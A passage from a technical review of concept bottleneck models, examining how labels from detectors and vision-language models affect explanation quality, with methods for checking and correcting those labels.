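| Several objects that all share the concept, true labels | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept, true labels | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Very different images, such as abstract patterns, true labels | 0.77 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Single objects, 25% of true labels flipped at random | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
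| Single objects, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Single objects, labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Single objects, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The random errors did almost no damage, as the theory predicts. With Grounding DINO's labels, the oracle was right 4% of the time, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. The model's own answers were always right, so the problem didn't show up in its accuracy. Its answer layer must have used information in the scores beyond what their names describe, much as other models can when their concepts are random.

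The oracle almost always failed, even though concept accuracy was 0.85. Suppose there are four shapes, three colours and three textures, which would make 36 kinds of object. Each image then has three of the ten concepts, so a layer that always answered "absent" would score 0.70. An accuracy of 0.85 means an average of 1.5 errors per image, and a single texture error is enough to turn a striped square into a spotted one. If the errors were independent, all ten concepts would be right in about 20% of the images. The oracle succeeded much less often than that, which suggests that nearly every image had at least one error that mattered.

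Concept accuracy can also understate how well a layer has learned the concepts. The layer trained on images whose objects all shared the concept got only 70% of the concepts right, but the oracle got 99% of the answers right. The scores were probably in the right order, but some were on the wrong side of the cut-off. For example, if a square scores 0.8 for "square" and 0.6 for "circle", a cut-off of 0.5 counts both concepts as present, but a rule that picks the higher score gets the right answer.

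### Why the worst labeller had the lowest error correlation

Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labellers by the average absolute correlation between their errors and the network's features, where lower is better. Grounding DINO averaged 0.142, CLIP 0.152 and DINOv3 0.155. Ranking them by the oracle's accuracy reverses this order.

A correlation doesn't measure how many errors there are, because it divides by how much they vary. A labeller with few errors and one with many can therefore have the same correlation. Averaging over features also hides strong correlations. If a labeller's errors had a correlation of 0.9 with five of 64 features and 0.08 with the rest, the average would be only 0.144, although those five features might be the ones that detect the concept. The researchers say that errors must be both large and correlated to do harm, but ranking labellers by correlation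 alone ignores the size of the errors. The three averages also differ very little.

Grounding DINO's result on Elements is weak evidence of how well it labels photographs. It was trained on natural images, and it mostly failed to detect the concepts in Elements' drawings, though it labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly. But on CUB's photographs, Srivastava and colleagues found that it missed few attributes and reported many that weren't there.

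The errors seem to be systematic on photographs too. For the first 50 of CUB's concepts, the errors of all three labellers correlated significantly with the features of a ResNet18, while randomly flipping 40% of the labels produced hardly any significant correlations. But the correlations could be weak, because with 512 features and CUB's 5,994 training photographs, a correlation of about 0.06 would be significant even after a strict correction for the number of tests. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes by the people who labelled CUB. Schmalwasser and colleagues didn't report an oracle's accuracy for the birds, so it is unclear how much these errors would distort an explanation.

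### When random errors do a lot of damage

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion about random errors. They flipped each of CUB's concept labels with a fixed probability, then trained the concept layer and the answer layer on the resulting data, separately or jointly.

| Labels flipped | Concepts right (separate) | Species right (separate) | Concepts right (joint) | Species right (joint) |
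|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 92.4% | – |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 85.9% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 67.6% | 59.8% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 57.3% | 50.1% |

At 40%, separate training gives nearly the same results as Grounding DINO's labels did on Elements, with about 85% of the concepts and 4% of the answers correct. Joint training keeps species accuracy much higher, but only because it lets the concept scores stop matching the concepts they are named after. A jointly trained model that names half the species correctly may look usable, but its explanations would rely on concept scores that are little better than chance.

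The amount of data partly explains the difference from Elements. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, and before the flips, all photographs of a species had the same labels. Even a majority vote over 30 photographs would get about 14% of the labels wrong when 40% are flipped, but only 0.2% wrong when 25% are flipped. The results on AwA2, which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, support this explanation. With 30% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell by 9 points on AwA2 and by 51 points on CUB.

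This can't be the only reason, because concept accuracy on CUB fell by five points even at 20%, where a majority vote would correct nearly all the errors. Park and colleagues retrained the whole network on the flipped labels, and a large network can memorise wrong labels for individual photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the network fixed and trained only a linear layer, which can memorise far less. Their condition also concerns averages over all possible images, so errors may not cancel out in a small sample.

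Labelling errors also affect the answer layer. The oracle on Elements used the correct rule, but the answer layer in Park and colleagues' model had to learn its rule from flipped labels. When they replaced every concept score with the true value, the model trained on clean labels identified 99.8% of the birds, while the one trained with 40% of the labels flipped identified only 53.1%. Much of the damage was therefore in the weights that connect concepts to species, and a user could not undo it by correcting every concept.

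### Which concepts suffer, and what helps

Accuracy fell much more for some concepts than for others, although every label had the same chance of being flipped. For each species, Park and colleagues called a concept susceptible if its accuracy dropped more than average. About 23% of concepts were susceptible. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% for these concepts and 98.6% for the others.

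The researchers suggest that the susceptible concepts are more ambiguous. A simpler explanation is that they are mostly attributes the species has. Most attributes are absent from any one bird, so a model that has learned little will tend to predict "absent". That prediction is right for most concepts but wrong for the ones that identify the species. This would also explain why the five most influential concepts were all susceptible for 189 of the 200 species.

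With 20% of the labels flipped, the most important concepts for Le Conte's sparrow stayed in largely the same order. With 40% flipped, "grey back" and "yellow upper tail" lost almost all their weight, and irrelevant concepts took their place.

Park and colleagues tested two remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method, favours weights that still work well after small changes, which makes it harder for the model to fit individual wrong labels. With 20% of the labels flipped, it raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2%. The other remedy has a person correct the concepts that the model is least certain about. Correcting five per photograph raised accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, while correcting five at random raised it only to 56.2%. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy reached only 12.4%, even with both remedies and ten corrected concepts. In these tests, the person's corrections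 were always right. When the researchers deliberately entered wrong corrections, models trained on flipped labels lost much more accuracy than the one trained on clean labels.

They also tried less uniform errors, such as flipping labels only within a group like wing colours, and found similar damage. But these errors were unrelated to what each photograph showed, so the experiments didn't test the kind of error a detector makes when it reports a boat wherever there is water.

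In another of their experiments, the errors were closer to systematic. ChatGPT labelled each species using CUB's list of attributes, and its labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time. A model trained on ChatGPT's labels still identified 68.5% of the birds, compared with 57.7% for a model trained with only 10% of the labels flipped at random. ChatGPT's labels were the same for every photograph of a species, so the network could learn them by recognising the species, whether or not they were true. Consistent errors can therefore be harder to notice than random ones, because accuracy may barely fall even when the explanation describes the bird incorrectly.

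### Real objects and predicted objects

Labelling errors can also determine whether objects seem a good basis for recognising scenes. Daniels and Metaxas (2022), in *A Dynamic Data Driven Approach for Explainable Scene Understanding*, recorded which of 316 kinds of object were present in eight views of each of 490 places, such as kitchens, churches and theatres. They kept the 201 kinds that appeared in at least five images, then trained a linear classifier to recognise 14 kinds of place from a list of the objects present, which was supplied by people in one version and predicted by a ResNet18 in another.

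| What the classifier received | Accuracy, one view | Accuracy, all eight views |
|---|---|---|
| Objects labelled by people | 65.4% | 79.3% |
| Objects predicted by a network | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| The photograph itself (ordinary ResNet18) | 50.4% | 58.6% |
| Groups of objects, from human labels | 62.0% | 68.4% |
| Groups of objects, predicted by a network | 47.6% | 60.7% |

With correct labels, the list of objects was a much better basis than the photograph. With predicted labels, it was slightly worse, though the gap for eight views was only three of the 140 test places. The network was bad at recognising most of the objects, many of which were small and had few training examples. A modern detector would surely do better.

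As a remedy, Daniels and Metaxas replaced the objects with 30 groups of objects that often appear together, such as a mirror, a sink, soap and towels. A network can recognise such a group even if it misses the soap. Using groups lowered the accuracy for eight views by 11 points with human labels, but raised it by four points with predicted labels.

The groups make the explanation vaguer, since it no longer shows whether there was a sink. They also make the label depend on context. If the network assigns the group label based on only a mirror and towels, the explanation includes a sink that may not be there.

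### Detectors that rely on the background

Detectors that label single objects also use context. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues traced the scores of individual boxes back through a detector to find which internal channels contributed and which parts of the picture each one responded to. For each channel, they calculated a context score, the share of its positive contribution that came from outside the object's box.

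In the detector YOLOv6, some of the channels that supported "frisbee" responded to dogs. Painting the dog out of one photograph made the detector miss the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. The average effect is modest, but it can push a borderline frisbee detection below the confidence threshold.

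The detector depended more on people to recognise surfboards than on surfboards to recognise people. In the training photographs, 97% of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. Switching off channels that responded to people lowered the surfboard score more than switching off surfboard channels lowered the score for people. In some photographs, switching off just three background channels made the detector miss the surfboard.

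Such a detector will miss more surfboards on an empty beach than under a surfer. Its errors depend on what else is in the picture, which can make a false explanation more convincing than it would be with perfect labels. To see how, return to the beds and lamps, but suppose that the classifier relies only on the lamp and that "lamp" isn't on the list of objects. The detector finds 70% of the beds in both of the imperfect cases below:

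| Bed labels | Average score, "bed" | Average score, "no bed" | Apparent effect of the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Finds 70% of beds, with or without a lamp | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Finds 85% of beds near a lamp and 10% of the others | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

The bed has no real effect on this classifier, but it looks important even with perfect labels because beds and lamps often appear together. This false effect shrinks if the detector misses beds at random, but grows if it misses them more often when there is no lamp, because most of the beds it labels then have a lamp beside them.

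## Checking and correcting the detector's labels

Someone has to compare a detector's labels with the pictures to discover that it finds beds mainly when they are beside lamps. The simplest way is to check a random sample by hand.

### How many images to check by hand

To estimate a detector's precision on "bed", draw photographs at random from those it labelled "bed" and count how many contain one. If the sample has $n$ photographs and a share $p$ of the labels is right, the usual 95% margin of error is $E = 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so

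$$n = p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{E}\right)^2$$

We don't know $p$ in advance, but $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25. For a margin of five points, the formula then gives a sample size of 0.25 × (1.96/0.05)² = 384.16, which MacEwan University's *10.4 Margin of Error and Sample Size Calculation for Proportion* rounds up to 385. This number is the same whether the collection has ten thousand photographs or a million. If we know the precision is at least 80%, 246 photographs are enough, and if we know it is at least 95%, the formula gives 73.

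The last figure is too low. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) show in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the usual margin is unreliable for proportions near 0 or 1. In one of their examples, a "95%" interval from 592 samples contains the true value only 79% of the time. For samples of more than 40, they recommend a correction that amounts to adding two right labels and two wrong ones before calculating. If 70 of 73 labels are right, the usual interval runs from 91.3% to an impossible 100.4%. The corrected interval runs from 88.0% to 99.0%, which is slightly too wide, so about 100 photographs would be safer.

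Checking 385 photographs for each of 150 concepts means 57,750 checks, which take about 80 hours at five seconds each. A single precision figure for a concept also doesn't reveal systematic errors, which distort explanations most. To compare the precision for beds with and without a lamp nearby, for example, a researcher needs 385 photographs of each kind.

Checking for missed objects takes more work. Suppose a detector reports a lamp in 2,000 of 10,000 photographs and is right about 90% of them, and 5% of the other 8,000 contain a lamp it missed. It has found 1,800 lamps and missed 400, so its recall is 82%. But if the 5% is uncertain by five points, recall could be anything from 69% to 100%. Estimating the 5% to within one point requires checking 1,825 of the photographs in which the detector reported no lamp.

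*Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector* (Anirudh and Turaga, 2014) reduces this work with pooled testing, a method from epidemiology. A laboratory can mix samples from several people, and one negative result clears them all. Similarly, a person could check a sheet of ten photographs for missed lamps. If 60% of the sheets have none, the share of photographs with a missed lamp is about $1 - 0.6^{1/10}$, or 5%. Anirudh and Turaga's estimates of precision and recall were close to the true values after they looked at only 5–10% of the data.

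If the detector's errors are unrelated to the classifier's score, the results can also be used to correct an explanation for attenuation. In the lamp example, the correction divides the measured effect of 0.34 by 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85, which gives 0.40.

### Spreading a few human labels to the other images

VH-CBM, the method in *Concepts Worth Having*, replaces the detector's labels instead of checking them. An expert labels a few hundred images, and the method estimates the labels for the rest. It uses CLIP's embeddings, in which similar images tend to lie close together, but takes no labels from a vision-language model. It also works with embeddings from DINOv3, which was trained on images without text.

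The estimates come from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts unknown values from known ones nearby and calculates how uncertain each prediction is. The similarity of two images with embeddings $a$ and $b$ is

$$K(a,b) = \alpha^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the scores vary and $\rho$ sets how far the influence of a label reaches. In a simplified version, let both be 1, and let a score of 1 mean "bed", −1 "no bed" and 0 "no information". If the expert has labelled just one photograph, which shows a bed, the predicted score for another photograph is $K$ and its variance is $1 - K^2$:

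| Distance from the labelled photograph | Predicted score | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The variance shows which label to request next. Labelling the photograph at distance 0.5 would add little, since its score is already fairly certain, while labelling the one at distance 3 would provide information about a different kind of picture.

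VH-CBM starts with 40 fully labelled images and adds the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds. In each round on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 39 concepts, it draws 95 images at random and asks an expert to label the 2,340 most uncertain of their 3,705 image–concept pairs. The expert might label the hat in one photograph and the glasses in another. Drawing the images at random first keeps near-duplicates from filling a whole round.

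The table shows how accurate the concepts were after 340 images. The score is F1, averaged over "present" and "absent". LF-CBM and VLG-CBM used no human concept labels.

| Dataset | Share of images labelled | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM | Ordinary bottleneck model, 340 labelled images | VH-CBM, CLIP | VH-CBM, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d (rendered objects) | 0.71% | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
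| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Derma (skin lesions) | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Labelling about 1% of the images gave much better concepts than the model-guided methods on Shapes3d and clearly better ones on CelebA. The comparison with the ordinary bottleneck model is less informative because that model uses a ResNet18, so some of VH-CBM's lead over it probably comes from better embeddings.

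VH-CBM's scores are also much better calibrated. A score of 0.8 is well calibrated if 80% of the images that receive it contain the concept. To measure calibration error, the researchers sort the images by score, add up the differences between the concept's presence (1 or 0) and the score, and measure how far this running total strays. If a model gives 100 images a score of 0.9 and 60 contain the concept, the error is about 0.30. VH-CBM's error was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for VLG-CBM and 0.14 to 0.40 for LF-CBM.

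The gains are small in some cases. On CUB, VH-CBM with CLIP beat VLG-CBM by only three points, although people had supplied about 38,000 labels (340 images with 112 concepts each). With DINOv3, a plain linear model trained on the same embeddings did at least as well as VH-CBM on CelebA and Derma.

Compared with labelling random images, choosing labels by uncertainty raised the F1 score by only one to three points with CLIP. With DINOv3, it made no difference on CUB and lowered the score by two to four points on the other datasets. One reason may be that each round requests labels for 63% of the pairs it considers, so it can't be very selective.

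VH-CBM can correct the detector when it misses an object or reports one that isn't there, but only if the object affects the embedding enough. Two photographs of the same bedroom, one with a small lamp and one without, may have almost the same embedding. The method would give both the same label, with low uncertainty. It also can't ensure that a label is right for the right reason. If all the boats the expert labels are on water, the method may rely on the water to label boats. The researchers measured how far each score reflects only its own concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. With CLIP, VH-CBM got 0.81 on Shapes3d but only 0.40 on CelebA.

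### Checking where the evidence for a concept lies

*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* addresses this problem with EA-CBM, an evidence-aligned concept bottleneck model. CLIP divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid and computes features $F(p)$ for each cell $p$. EA-CBM turns these into an evidence map for each concept $c$, and the concept's score is the map's average:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{256}\sum_p \big(w_c \cdot F(p) + b_c\big)$$

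The weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$ are learned. A user can see exactly how much each cell added to the score for "bed".

Training uses images in which the concepts' regions are marked. One objective makes the features inside the bed's region match the weights for "bed" better than the weights for other concepts. Another makes the map positive inside the region and negative outside it. These two objectives don't guarantee that the score depends on the bed. CLIP mixes information between cells, so a cell on the bed can also carry information about the lamp. The third objective therefore trains the score to fall when the marked region is blurred and to stay about the same when other regions of similar size are blurred instead.

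The main measure is the concept trustworthiness score (CTS). For each test image that contained a concept, the researchers found the point that contributed most to the concept's score and centred a 90 × 90 pixel window on it. They counted a hit if the window touched the marked region. This test is generous because the window covers 16% of the image. They also removed the marked region and compared the drop in score with the drop from removing a similar area elsewhere on the same object. If the marked region mattered no more than the other area, removing it would cause the larger drop about half the time.

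"Location only" in the table means training with the first two objectives. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | CTS, no region training | CTS, location only | CTS, all objectives | Larger drop for marked region, no region training | Same, location only | Same, all objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (object parts) | 39.9 | 82.9 | 83.6 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 78.2 |
| Pascal-Part | 35.6 | 89.4 | 89.7 | 78.2 | 79.7 | 94.2 |
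| MonuMAI | 49.2 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 82.3 | 83.6 | 95.5 |
| FunnyBirds (rendered birds) | 33.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 92.9 | 93.9 | 96.4 |
| CUB | 17.8 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 66.3 | 66.6 | 96.1 |
| CelebA | 64.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 90.8 | 100.0 |

Region training hardly changed how accurately the model predicted concepts. Mean average precision changed by 2.5 points on MonuMAI and by less than one point elsewhere. So a test of concept accuracy would not have revealed that the evidence was in the wrong place.

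However, CTS is a poor guide to what the score depends on. On CUB, location training raised CTS from 17.8% to 98.2%, which means the map now peaked in the right place, but the removal test showed that the score's dependence on that place barely changed. On FunnyBirds, the untrained map usually peaked in the wrong place, although the score already depended on the right one. Only the blurring objective clearly improved the removal test result on every dataset, partly because it trains for something very similar, though the test fills in the removed region differently. Even with this objective, removing the marked region lowered the score by an average of only 0.20 standard deviations on one dataset.

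The best earlier model on each dataset had a CTS between 56.0% and 91.3%. VLG-CBM, which learns from Grounding DINO's labels, scored between 17.5% and 61.8%, though concepts that a model left out counted as misses. EA-CBM still beat all the earlier models with regions marked in only 5% of the training images (53 photographs for MonuMAI and 200 for CUB).

EA-CBM is useful for catching a "boat" score that depends on water, but it doesn't catch errors in the labels it learns from. CTS covers only images that contain the concept, so it can't reveal objects that were labeled but aren't in the image. It also can't check concepts without a region, such as a bird's overall size. A detector could mark the regions more cheaply than people, but if it put the box for a frisbee around a dog, EA-CBM would learn to base its "frisbee" score on the dog.

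### Masking parts of the image to test the labeller

EA-CBM has to be trained, but *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to a labeller that is already trained. It divides an image into about seven patches of similar colour and makes 50 copies with different patches blacked out. It then runs the labeller on each copy, records how much the labeller's confidence in each concept changes, and trains a surrogate model to predict these changes from which patches were blacked out. The surrogate shows which patches matter for each concept.

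They tested two labellers on 40 photographs of retinas, ten from each of four public collections. MedSAM, a segmentation model for medical images, outlines structures, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL answers a fixed question about them. The concepts were lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The table shows the correlation between how much of a concept's evidence was masked and how much the labeller's response changed.

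| Labeller and concept | HRF | APTOS | ODIR | IDRiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, lesions | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| MedSAM, vessels | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| MedSAM, optic disc | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, lesions | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, vessels | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, optic disc | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

MedSAM did better on lesions, and Qwen2.5-VL did better on vessels in every collection. The vessel result may be less impressive than it looks, because vessels run through most of the retina. Blacking out more of the picture nearly always hides more of them, so a model that became less confident as the picture got darker would also score well. The surrogate explained 85% of the variation in MedSAM's responses on average, compared with 51% for Qwen2.5-VL. For Qwen2.5-VL's vessels on ODIR, one version explained only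 6%, so its list of important patches is of little use there.

Mollapour and colleagues also added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the explanations before and after overlapped. With the date added, MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc overlapped by at least 0.96 in all four collections. With the logo, they overlapped by at least 0.91 in three collections but only 0.45 in IDRiD. With the date added, Qwen2.5-VL's lesion explanations overlapped by at least 0.98. This stability isn't evidence of accuracy, because their overlap on ODIR was 1.00 although the correlation for lesions was only 0.18.

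For a bedroom photograph, the same test could black out the lamp and check whether the detector's confidence in "bed" falls. This would catch a correct label given for the wrong reason, and a label that depends on a logo. The test is much less useful when the detector misses objects or reports objects that aren't there. If it misses a lesion completely, its confidence may be low in every copy of the photograph, so masking reveals nothing. If it mistakes a shadow for a lesion, blacking out the shadow lowers its confidence just as blacking out a real lesion would. To find either error, someone who can recognise a lesion has to look at the photograph.
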